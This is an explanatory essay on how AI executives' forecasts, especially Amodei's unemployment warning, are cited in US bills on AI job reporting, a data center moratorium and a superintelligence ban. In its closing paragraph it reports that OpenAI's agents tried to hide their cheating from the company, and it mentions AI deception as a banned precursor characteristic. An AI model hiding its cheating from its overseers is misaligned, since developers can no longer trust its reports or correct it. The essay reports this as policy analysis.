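According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Ten percent would match the worst month after the 2008 financial crisis, and 20 percent would exceed anything since the Great Depression. The wording of the forecast is the reporters' paraphrase, although people often repeat it as a quotation. The closest Amodei comes in his own words is a scenario in which medicine cures cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Axios called this "one very possible scenario" in his mind. The 20 percent figure therefore came from a scenario of rapid economic growth, with no probability attached.

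Amodei also thought that people could change the outcome. He said they could not stop the train but could "steer it 10 degrees in a different direction". He wanted companies and the government to warn workers early so that they could reconsider their careers. He suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of an AI model and redistribute it.

Amodei offered little support for his figures, and the article describes no economic model or survey behind them. He relied on what AI could already do, since Anthropic had just released models that wrote software nearly as well as people, and on his judgement that employers would move "in a small amount of time" from using AI to help workers to using it to replace them. Anthropic's own research showed that most people were still using AI as a helper. Axios also described the order of events that Amodei and others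 feared: companies would first stop creating new jobs, then stop filling the jobs of people who left, and only then replace existing workers with machines. That sequence has turned out to be more useful than the percentages, because statisticians can use it to decide where to look first.

The forecast's figures for job losses and unemployment are hard to reconcile. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so raising unemployment from roughly 4 percent to 10 would put about 10 million more people out of work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) counts about 32 million jobs, at all levels, at white-collar employers. Half of the entry-level jobs among these would be well short of 10 million. Either Amodei had a much broader idea of white-collar work, or he expected the losses to spread beyond those jobs.

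Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting the same technology. He acknowledged that critics reply "You're just hyping it up", and asked them to consider what would happen if the warnings were right. The tax is a better example of a statement against interest than the forecast, since he pointed out that it would cost him money. But the tax also implied an enormous market for AI. Axios thought it could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as Amodei expected. At 3 percent, each trillion raised would require about $33 trillion of revenue, more than the United States economy produces in a year.

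### How one man's estimate became what "experts project"

Hawley and Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, S. 3108, on November 5, 2025. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* reported that they cited Amodei's warning, along with other forecasts, as reasons for the bill. That account gave the timeframe as "the next five years" instead of Amodei's "one to five years". This small change drops the suggestion that mass unemployment might arrive as early as 2026, the part of the forecast that could be disproved first.

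The senators' releases announcing the bill cite unnamed experts, not Amodei. *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025) quotes Hawley as saying that "experts project AI could drive unemployment up to 10-20%" within five years. *Hawley, Warner to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Revealing Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) has the same wording.

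Hawley kept the word "could", so he still presented the forecast as a possibility. But he attributed the figure to "experts", a word that suggests people with nothing to sell, so readers of his statement can't tell that it came from someone who sells AI. Readers who knew that could reasonably discount the forecast as advertising or give it extra credit as an insider's view.

The 10 to 20 percent range in Hawley's statement is exactly the one in Amodei's interview, although the statement's plural attributes it to more than one person. If several economists had reached that range using different methods, each would be a partial check on the others, but other forecasters did not share it. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate, published that August, that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers. Even displacement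 on that scale would add less than 6 or 7 points to the unemployment rate, because many displaced workers find other jobs. The word "project" also implies that someone calculated the figure from data, and Amodei had offered no calculation.

It would have taken only a few more words to say accurately that the head of one leading AI company thinks unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. That statement would still have supported the bill, because a senator can argue for better data without claiming that the answer is already known.

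### What companies would have to report

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) has no findings and does not mention Amodei or any other forecaster. The duty it creates is simple. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, every company listed on a stock exchange and every federal agency would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people in the United States it had

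- laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work;
- hired because it had adopted AI;
- retrained, or helped to retrain, because of AI.

An employer covered by the bill would also have to count the vacated jobs it decided not to fill because AI could do the work. The senators' announcement did not mention these unfilled jobs, though they may be the most important category, since employers can shrink a workforce for years without laying anybody off. The department would publish the figures within 60 days of the quarter's end and estimate twice a year whether AI was adding or removing jobs overall. It would have six months after the bill became law to decide which large private companies to include. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report or for reporting inaccurately.

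In each category the job change must be "substantially due" to AI, which the bill does not define. Suppose a bank dismisses 1,000 clerks after a bad year and the remaining staff use AI to cover the work. Honest managers could disagree about whether to blame the bad year and report no AI layoffs or to report all 1,000. A dishonest manager might overstate the number to impress investors with how quickly the company is automating, or understate it to avoid attacks from politicians.

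David Kertai of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made this objection within weeks in *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion* (2025). He predicted "inconsistent and largely meaningless data" and a misleading story about AI layoffs that would stigmatise the technology. His prediction about the data is persuasive. His prediction about stigma assumes that companies would exaggerate AI's role, but a company worried about stigma would play it down. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, which reviews six bills introduced in the year to March 2026, also treats as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calls employers' data valuable but limited as a guide to how new technologies affect jobs.

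### Whether a doubtful forecast is a good reason to collect data

In principle, uncertainty about Amodei's forecast strengthens the case for a reporting requirement. If Congress were certain he was right, it should skip the reporting and spend the money on unemployment insurance, and if it were certain he was wrong, it could do nothing. Measurement is useful when a senator gives the forecast, say, a 5 or 10 percent chance and wants to know early if the odds are rising. GovAI warns that Congress could waste money on job losses that never come, or leave workers without help when they do. If the forecast proves wrong, a reporting requirement will have done little harm, unlike a tax or a ban.

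S. 3108 would miss some of the most likely evidence that the forecast is coming true, because it counts unfilled jobs only if somebody held them in the previous quarter. If an accounting firm that would normally add 100 trainees a year stopped growing because of AI, it would report no layoffs and no unfilled jobs. Yet a halt in growth like this is the first step in the sequence that Axios described.

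Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested a better method to a Senate subcommittee in July 2026. She proposed linking companies' answers about whether they use AI to records of whom they hire and what they pay, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, without managers having to guess at the cause of a layoff. She also wanted employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file.

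The case for better data doesn't depend on Amodei's forecast. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) makes that case by pointing out that foreign competition and factory automation displaced millions of American workers over five decades, and that the government's data was inadequate for responding to either. The findings in another bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, also rest on gaps in the data. Uncertainty is a safer justification for a survey than Amodei's figures, which will make a senator who cited them look foolish if unemployment is still low in 2030.

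### The bill's progress, and its rivals

S. 3108 is still in committee. PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, which tracks the bill, lists no action after its referral to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day the senators introduced it. AIP's tracker, also titled *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, shows two Democratic co-sponsors and no Republican besides Hawley. Unless the Senate acts within weeks, the bill will die when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

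In April 2026 Warner and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a competing bill, the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), under which AI developers and users would disclose workforce data voluntarily. In the 2025 announcement of the Hawley-Warner bill, Hawley had said that AI was "already replacing American workers". The summary of the new bill, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), describes AI as "primarily changing the nature of jobs rather than directly eliminating jobs". Warner still wanted measurement, but he now described the problem much more calmly. A voluntary scheme avoids a fight with employers, but it collects data mainly from those with good news.

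The same committee also had before it the PREPARE Act, which Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had introduced in December 2025. It would add questions about AI to existing federal surveys and require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Banks chaired the July hearing and used it to promote the bill, with support from John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. In *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*, Anne Wall, Google's head of federal government affairs, endorsed the PREPARE Act, the Warner-Budd bill and more than 20 others. She did not include S. 3108 or explain its absence. The PREPARE Act's disclosure rule for mass layoffs is much lighter than that of S. 3108, which would require a quarterly account of all the layoffs, hiring and retraining that AI has caused.

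By the following summer, Hawley had stopped using the forecast, at least in his most prominent article on the subject. *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026), published in The Free Press, cites a report in The Economist that nearly one in five American workers thinks AI or automation is likely to replace them. It also quotes Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, as saying that AI would leave humans unnecessary "for most things". The Economist's figure measures workers' fears, which may partly reflect what they have heard from executives, and Hawley used the Gates quotation to argue that a life without work would be "a crisis of meaning". Neither is a forecast of unemployment. Hawley rejected as Silicon Valley's cure a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which Amodei was calling for that same month. He wrote that it "gets the diagnosis backward",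 since people need the dignity of work as well as money, and he wanted the government to study the job market and help working people adapt to it.

Other legislators gave various reasons. Sanders quoted Musk and Suleyman on jobs. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, supporters of a single federal law ask for better data and for disclosure when AI is a substantial factor in a mass layoff, so policymakers can respond "with facts instead of guesswork". Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed making AI companies pay for retraining and a stronger safety net, an idea similar to Amodei's token tax. His office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects endorsements from the Teamsters and teachers' unions, but none of those leaders relied on an unemployment forecast to support the act.

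In October 2026, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, made the most sensible use of an uncertain forecast. His bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Congress would not have to decide now whether Amodei is right, because the longer benefits would start only if that jump happened, and they would not require a new law at that point.

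### How the forecast has fared

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, said in June 2025, soon after the forecast, that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Axios contrasted Amodei with Altman, whom it presented as an optimist. It quoted a September 2024 essay, published before the forecast, in which Altman imagined how prosperous today's world would look to a lamplighter. Both Huang and Altman have an interest in reassuring people, since workers who expect to lose their jobs may vote for politicians who want to restrict AI.

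Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is a more surprising critic because he works for Amodei. In July 2026 he published an essay drawing on 18 months of the company's research, in which he found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, with roughly one job opening for every unemployed person. McCrory also compared workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude with workers whose jobs include few. Unemployment had not risen faster in the first group, as it should have if AI were replacing people on a large scale.

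McCrory's view is somewhat more credible because he contradicted his chief executive in public, though Anthropic may also benefit when one of its own economists reassures people. His comparison would leave out graduates who have never had a job, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last one. McCrory did acknowledge separately that hiring had weakened for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

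Most of the evidence of harm concerns entry-level workers. Research led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, summarised by PYMNTS, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to their peers since late 2022, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers still advertise entry-level jobs but now ask for skills that beginners rarely have.

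The largest estimate of missing jobs came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. Irwin and Brown reported that, by this estimate, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

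That is the first step in the sequence from Amodei's interview, but it also happens when companies have hired too many people and are waiting for the surplus to leave. The researchers themselves mention high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing favours those explanations for the early part of the decline, since Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the losses in finance, information and business services from late 2022, when ChatGPT was brand new and could not have replaced many people. Palagashvili told the Senate that hiring of young workers may also have slowed before the main AI models appeared. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the choice of trend, because white-collar employment might not have kept growing at its old rate without AI.

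Another comparison in the report is better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings that were entry-level was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. A general slowdown would not obviously produce that difference. RAISE US has some interest in finding a problem to solve, since the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched it in June to help workers adjust to AI (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026), but the decline is modest.

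So far, Amodei seems to have been right that entry-level workers would feel the effects first, but his estimate of how many would be affected seems far too high. The entry-level share of job postings has fallen by up to 8 percent, far less than the loss of half of all entry-level jobs that he warned of. Even if each of the 1.5 million missing jobs had left someone unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about one percentage point higher, near 5 percent. His predictions about the technology have been more accurate than those about how employers would respond, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

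Amodei's own account has also changed. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, people would concentrate on the other 10 percent and become ten times as productive. That keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times as much. If they want only twice as much, a firm of 100 people needs just 20 of them. By June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Legislators can find an Amodei quotation for either side of the argument, so they should at least give the date of any they use.

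The forecast's five years end in May 2030. Amodei said only that these things "could" happen, so low unemployment then would not strictly prove him wrong. McCrory made a prediction that is easier to test. In July 2026 he wrote that AI would probably not have pushed up unemployment noticeably by the following summer.

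## The data center moratorium bill, which quotes executives in its text

Hawley and Warner left executives out of the text of their jobs bill, but Bernie Sanders filled the opening of his next AI bill with quotations from them. He first made the argument in a Senate speech on February 25, 2026, a month before he introduced the bill. In the speech, which the Congressional Record titles *Artificial Intelligence*, Sanders (2026) began by asking who was pushing AI and who would benefit. He named Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor Peter Thiel. He asked whether they were spending hundreds of billions of dollars to help people who struggle to pay for groceries, and answered, "Maybe, but I don't think so."

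Sanders then quoted the industry's leaders "in their own words" to show what they expected to happen to workers. He argued, roughly, that the people building AI know the technology well, expect to profit from it, and say it will do most of the work that people now do. They may be exaggerating, he reasoned, but Congress has no plan for even a milder version of what they describe, so it should slow data center construction until it has one.

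### Believing people you distrust

Sanders told the Senate that the men making these forecasts would gain from replacing workers. He therefore treated the forecasts more like plans, not as statements against interest. People don't need to trust the executives to believe such plans, because the executives stand to profit from carrying them out.

The reasoning works well for judging what executives intend. Sanders also cited the companies' actions, saying that four of them would spend about $670 billion on data centers in 2026. That spending shows that the companies expect customers to pay for AI, but it doesn't show that AI will replace workers, since an employer might pay as readily for a machine that helps his staff. Musk also lacks the control over "all jobs" that a developer has over his own houses, because nearly all of those jobs are at companies Musk doesn't own.

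Sanders made the argument look stronger by presenting a worry as a goal. He said that AI leaders aimed to replace workers in general, citing Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute for humans". Amodei used the phrase in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, to explain why he feared that people who lose their jobs to AI might not find others. Farmers displaced by machinery could go to work in factories, but AI would probably be good at the new jobs too. Amodei's company may profit if that happens, but in this passage he was warning about it.

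Sanders also told senators that, according to Amodei, recent breakthroughs showed that AI was only "a few years" from being better than humans at essentially everything. Amodei had said this would happen if AI kept improving at the same exponential rate, "which is not certain".

Even a senator who distrusts the executives can learn from them what they are trying to build, but he needs other evidence to estimate how many jobs will disappear, and when. Sanders cited Stanford research that, by his account, found a 16 percent relative decline in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI. He also cited a 2025 report he had released as the senior minority member of the Senate committee on health, education and labour. It found that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, including those of 47 percent of truck drivers, 64 percent of accountants and 89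 percent of fast-food workers.

The Stanford figure is a measurement of one age group. The committee's figure is a forecast, like Amodei's, but a much bolder one, since 100 million is more than half of the American labour force. Anyone who thinks the executives are exaggerating has at least as much reason to doubt the committee's forecast.

### Sixteen findings, one of them about a data center

Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. The findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) consist of two lists. The first has ten entries meant to show that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. The second has six entries to support the claim that experts and the heads of the major AI companies have called for regulation and "reasonable pauses".

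The findings also state the fortunes of five of the men, from Musk's $826.6 billion down to Bill Gates's $101 billion. This is an odd detail for a law, but it follows from the speech. Sanders wants readers to notice how rich the speakers are and still take their predictions seriously.

Only four of the ten entries in the first list are statements by people who run AI companies or divisions: Musk, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, is a scientist who left Google in 2023. Jim Farley, who expects AI to eliminate half of white-collar jobs, runs Ford and knows AI mainly as a customer.

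The entry on Bezos does not quote him, but says he has "reportedly" pushed his staff for years to imagine a fully automated Amazon, with plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. The figure matches an October 2025 New York Times report based partly on internal documents. The American Bazaar's summary of that report describes 160,000 American jobs as ones Amazon would otherwise need to fill. At least part of the plan therefore seems to have been to avoid hiring people rather than to dismiss existing workers.

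According to Zuckerberg's entry, he is building a data center in Louisiana the size of Manhattan, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. This entry isn't a statement either, and it is the only one of the sixteen that concerns a data center. Sanders has given different figures for the center's electricity use. He told the Senate in February that it would use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, his later Wall Street Journal article, put the figure at 1.6 million homes.

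### The quotations and their originals

Most of the important quotations are easy to trace. The Russian state news agency TASS gives Musk's post about jobs in full in *Musk says AI, robots will replace humans, making work optional*, and The Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025) is a transcript of the podcast on which he talked about slowing down. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* contains Suleyman's complete sentence. Hetzner's *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state* (2024) gives Ellison's remark and its setting. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes the question Hassabis answered and his reply. Altman's passage about coordination comes from a post on OpenAI's website that he wrote with two colleagues.

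| Speaker | When and where | Original wording | What the bill does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | X, October 2025 | "Working will be optional, like growing your own vegetables" | Ends the sentence at "optional" |
| Musk | Podcast, December 2025 | "I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't" | Keeps the wish and "if he could"; omits "but I can't" |
| Amodei | Essay, January 2026 | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs "even as it accelerates economic growth" | Ends the sentence before "even as" |
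| Hassabis | Interview at Davos, January 2026 | "I think so", in reply to a question about a pause that everyone joined | Paraphrases him and keeps the condition |
| Altman | OpenAI post, May 2023 | "some degree of coordination among the leading development efforts" | Quotes him accurately |
| Suleyman | Financial Times interview, February 2026 | "most of those tasks will be fully automated" | Changes "those tasks" to white-collar work |
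| Ellison | Meeting with financial analysts, September 2024 | "Citizens will be on their best behavior" | Quotes him accurately but adds that he predicted a "surveillance state" |

The quotations are all real, and some of the cuts hardly matter. The cuts to Musk's are the most revealing. He compared work to growing vegetables when the shops are full, which people do for pleasure, so he was predicting a world so rich that people would work only if they felt like it. Sanders used the same words to warn that people would have no way to earn a living. The bill at least keeps "Working will be optional", while the Wall Street Journal article keeps only the claim that AI and robots will replace all jobs.

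Sanders has a good reply, which is that Musk doesn't say in his post who would pay for all this leisure. In the speech, Sanders asked how people would feed their families without an income. But that is an argument against Musk's forecast of plenty, and a reader who has seen only the shortened version doesn't know Musk made that forecast.

The missing half of Amodei's sentence affects the choice of remedy. If AI destroys jobs while the economy grows faster, there is more money to share with the people who lose their jobs. That supports the bill's demand that companies share their wealth with the public, but it is also a reason not to stop building data centers. In the same paragraph, Amodei agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. Less than six weeks after the bill appeared, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*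 that Amodei was changing his account of job losses. If the bill had passed, the statute would still have contained his earlier account.

Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, and a person can keep a job after a machine takes over most of its tasks. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because he began the sentence by talking about white-collar work, and Fortune (2026) reported that he expected AI to match people at "most, if not all professional tasks". The forecast can be checked in August 2027, when the 18 months end.

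Ellison's remark doesn't belong in the bill's list of leaders who have "warned about catastrophic consequences", because he wasn't warning anybody. Oracle (2024) dates the meeting to September 12 of that year, and Hetzner reports that Ellison saw a growing opportunity for his company to help the authorities analyse film from millions of cameras. The words "surveillance state" are in Hetzner's headline, not in Ellison's remark. The bill leaves out Ellison's statement that AI would also watch every police officer and report any problem. His remark may still be better evidence than a warning, because the objection that warnings are theatre doesn't apply to a man describing, with apparent approval, something he hopes to sell.

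The bill's use of dates is also careless. It joins Musk's 2025 post to his 2014 remark about "summoning the demon", made nine years before he started xAI, and dates neither. It correctly dates Altman's words to 2023, but he has since turned against government approval before release, which the bill would require. Although he once called for regulation, he opposed a six-month pause even in 2023.

The bill paraphrases Hassabis's frequent claim that AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders told the Senate that this meant 100 times the impact. Ten times as much change in a tenth of the time would make each year's change 100 times as great, but the total only ten times as great. Hassabis offers the numbers as a figure of speech, and he usually goes on to talk about the opportunities.

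### What the bill would stop

The bill defines an AI data center in two ways. The first definition covers a site of any size that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. The second covers a site that can draw more than 20 megawatts of power and has equipment typical of AI computing, meaning liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts per server rack. The second definition applies even if the owner denies that the site is for AI.

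From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building such a data center, or upgrade an existing one. Existing data centers could keep running, and companies could keep training new models in them. The 2023 open letter that the bill quotes called instead for a pause in training the most powerful models. A halt to construction would slow AI down only indirectly, by limiting the supply of computing power, and the effect would build up over years as planned sites failed to open.

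The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress had passed laws on three subjects and one of those laws had expressly ended the moratorium. The laws would have to require the government to review and approve AI products before release, and ensure that workers share in the gains from AI through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth. They would also have to require any new data center to create union jobs, operate without subsidies, win the consent of the surrounding community, and avoid raising electricity bills or worsening climate change.

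Congress could repeal these conditions at any time, but their purpose is to change what happens when it does nothing. Companies can now keep building if Congress doesn't act, and Sanders says in his article that the AI industry has spent more than $185 million to make sure it doesn't. Under the bill, inaction would mean no new data centers, so the industry would have to spend its money on getting a law passed.

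The bill is weaker on enforcement, because it sets no fine for a company that builds despite the moratorium. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water use, emissions, noise and wages, among other things, and could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

Another clause would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without laws "comparable" to the ones that would end the halt. Since the United States would not yet have those laws, probably no other country would qualify at first, and the ban would cover Britain and Japan as well as China. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says the export ban is how the bill would end the global race to build AI.

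One of these provisions, approval before release, fits the executives' words fairly well. It is close to the licence Altman wanted in 2023 and to the power to block models that Amodei proposed a few months after the bill appeared. In the statements included in the findings, no executive calls for local consent, union labour or an end to subsidies, which take up much of the rest.

### Whether it meets the executives' condition

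When Amodei gave his jobs warning in 2025, a writer at The Algorithmic Bridge replied, "Then stop." The executives say that stopping alone would achieve nothing because their competitors would carry on. The bill makes its best use of their statements when it accepts this argument.

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every other company and country would join it, and he said he thought so. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Amodei also said that a slower pace would be better for the world, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". He also said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, a remark Sanders's office dates to February.

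The bill reports the conditions both men set for a pause, so it does not misrepresent them as unconditional supporters. Whether their statements support this particular law depends on how far it would bring those conditions about.

A federal moratorium would apply to American companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day, so none of them would fall behind the others by obeying it. However, a company that had opened a huge data center the month before would keep that advantage for as long as the moratorium lasted.

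Sanders's bill would commit the United States to slowing down without waiting for other countries to do the same. Transformer compares the executives' position to a prisoner's dilemma, and a simple version shows what the export ban would have to achieve. Suppose two countries score 3 points each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and the other scores 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer 3 points to 1. With the United States committed to slowing down, the other country would score 3 by slowing down and 4 by racing, so it would race unless losing American hardware lowered its score for racing by more than 1 point.

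For a country that buys nearly all its AI chips from American companies, the loss might well be that large. The effect on China is harder to judge. Amodei writes in his essay that China is several years behind the United States in making the best chips in quantity, so an export ban would hurt. But in the week of the Davos meeting, Transformer noted reports that Nvidia's suppliers had paused production of parts for one of its chips while it was unclear whether China would let the chip in. If China is hesitant to accept American chips, it may not change its laws to get them.

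The bill's design is also flawed because it doesn't require others to slow down, which was the executives' condition. The export ban depends on whether a country has comparable safeguards, and those safeguards don't limit how fast it builds. A country that stopped building data centers altogether, as Hassabis imagined, could still lose access to American chips because it had no rules on union jobs, while a country that passed all the right laws could build as fast as it liked and buy as many chips as it could afford.

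So the bill would meet the condition in the United States but not abroad. Sanders can fairly quote Hassabis and Amodei as saying that the industry is moving too fast and that competition keeps them from slowing down alone, but not as supporting a halt that begins with the United States.

Amodei's essay shows an even wider gap between his position and the bill. He wants to stop selling chips to China, which he compares to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but his purpose is to keep democracies ahead. The bill would deny chips to democratic allies and stop the United States from adding to its own lead. He also warns against extreme measures taken in the name of humanity's survival, because he thinks they produce a backlash. For now he wants "limited rules while we learn" whether the evidence justifies stronger ones, though he sees a decent chance that it eventually will.

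Hassabis has since moved somewhat closer to Sanders. In July 2026, Semafor reported, he proposed that companies give new models to an American standards body 30 days before launch, which resembles the bill's demand for review before release. He also proposed that the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks, whereas the bill would start one as soon as the president signed it.

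### Support, objections and the bill's fate

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill with Sanders. In her statement she relied on harms that had already happened, not on executives' forecasts. She cited sexual deepfakes of women and children, immigration officers' use of AI for surveillance, and higher electricity bills near data centers. Sanders's office said that more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums on data centers and that 12 states were considering statewide ones. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate without a co-sponsor.

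His Wall Street Journal article cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 65 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their community and 74 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Both figures help his case, but neither measures support for a national halt. People often object to a data center near their homes without wanting to ban them everywhere, and someone who wants more regulation might prefer a safety-testing law. The article also drops Hassabis and Amodei, whose conditions are awkward for his argument. It relies instead on the 2023 open letter to argue for a pause and names Musk among the signers, though Musk launched xAI within months of signing.

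Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, agrees with Sanders about the power of technology billionaires but did not want a data center moratorium. Gambino reported in *'Slow this thing down'* from a February 2026 event at Stanford where both men appeared and Sanders read out executives' predictions. Khanna preferred to "steer" AI and proposed letting data centers expand with an emphasis on renewable energy and efficient water use.

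Khanna's approach addresses the complaints about water and pollution, and a government could adopt it without stopping construction. It does nothing about the danger of people losing control of AI, which Sanders also gave as a reason for the halt. The bill combines problems that call for different remedies, and a legislator who cares about only one of them has an easier way to address it than a moratorium.

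The most serious objection to the bill is that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it. The bill's opponents can support this objection by quoting Amodei, one of the executives the bill itself quotes. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he discussed the same objection to American laws that would measure or restrict AI's risks, and said, "That argument is absolutely correct." The laws he had in mind were far milder than a national halt to construction.

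Sanders had already answered the objection in his February speech, saying that being first to eliminate millions of jobs, or first to build an AI that destroys the planet, was "not a race anyone should win". His answer is persuasive if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, which would be as bad for the country that builds it as for everyone else, but less persuasive if the main danger is a hostile government using an AI it can control. Amodei's essay says that dictatorship backed by AI terrifies him. A halt with no end date could also easily outlast the American lead, since Hassabis said at Davos that the best Chinese companies were only about six months behind. American companies would not lose that lead immediately, because they would keep the data centers they already had.

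The Senate sent S. 4214 to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI and was unlikely to help a bill that would stop companies from building data centers. Like the Hawley-Warner bill, S. 4214 will expire in January unless Congress passes it first. By September 2026, Sanders had turned to a bill that would ban superintelligence.

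## The proposed ban on superintelligence and the companies' promises to pause

While the data center moratorium bill relies mainly on executives' predictions, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies more on their companies' promises. Sanders drew up the act with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They announced it on September 3, 2026, and released the text on September 23. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words", referring to promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their AI became too dangerous.

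### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill covers any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face "the corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve it. The sponsors compare these penalties to the ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

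The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so government delay would hurt the industry, as it would under the data center moratorium. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Altman asked for something similar in 2023 but later changed his mind.

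Superintelligence is hard to define in a law. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released a model called Astra the same day. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. A ban on AI that matches people might therefore have outlawed a product already on sale. The later text, as reporters describe it, covers only systems that outperform people.

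Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so it is difficult to ban a model based on its abilities. To address the danger earlier, the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. But Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had already tried to hide their cheating from the company, so a strict reading of "deceive" would cover existing AI.

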